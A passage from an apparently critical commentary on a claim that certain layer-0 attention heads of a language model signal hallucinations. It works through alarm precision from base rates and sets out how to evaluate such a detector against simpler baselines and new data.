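Balogh adds that the signal is available at the layer where the error originates. This is a causal claim, and the order of events counts against it. A model generates a token first, and its heads process that token only when the model predicts the next one. L0H1's response to a token therefore can't explain why the model generated that token, although it could affect later ones.

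How useful an alarm is depends on its precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If a share $b$ of new tokens belong to hallucinated statements, and the alarm sounds for a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of other new tokens, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

With $b = 2\%$ and L0H1's highest rate of $f = 4\%$, an alarm that caught half of the hallucinated tokens would have a precision of about 20%. If it flagged hallucinated and ordinary tokens at the same rate, its precision would be 2%, the same as picking new tokens at random. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from Balogh's data, because they contain no value for $r$.

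To measure $r$, researchers would have to generate answers with the model they want to monitor and ask people who cannot see the alarms to mark unsupported statements. They could choose the alarm's threshold on half of the answers and test it on the rest. If the test half contained 400 hallucinated tokens, each from a different answer, an estimate of $r$ near 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

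They should also compare the alarm with simpler signals, such as an exact search for the token in the earlier text, the similarity between its input vector and those of earlier tokens, and the probability that the model gave it. The first two comparisons are especially important for L0H1 and L0H5. Attention in layer 0 depends only on which tokens occur and where, before the model has combined any of them, so a short program that never looks inside the model might work just as well. The result could then read:

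> On 1,000 held-out answers from this model, an alarm based on L0H5 caught x% of the unsupported statements with a precision of y%. An alarm based on the similarity of input vectors caught z% at the same precision.

Success on one set of answers might not carry over to another. Joshi and colleagues make this point against the view that interpretability needs only good results on practical tasks. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the type of data changed. Researchers would therefore need to test the alarm on new topics and kinds of document, and on models that people actually use, where they would first have to find the corresponding heads.

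A claim that the heads produce hallucinations, or that changing them would prevent some, would need causal evidence. Balogh cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that tested such a link for a different type of head, retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from earlier in a long text. Wu and colleagues reported that removing these heads caused models to hallucinate.
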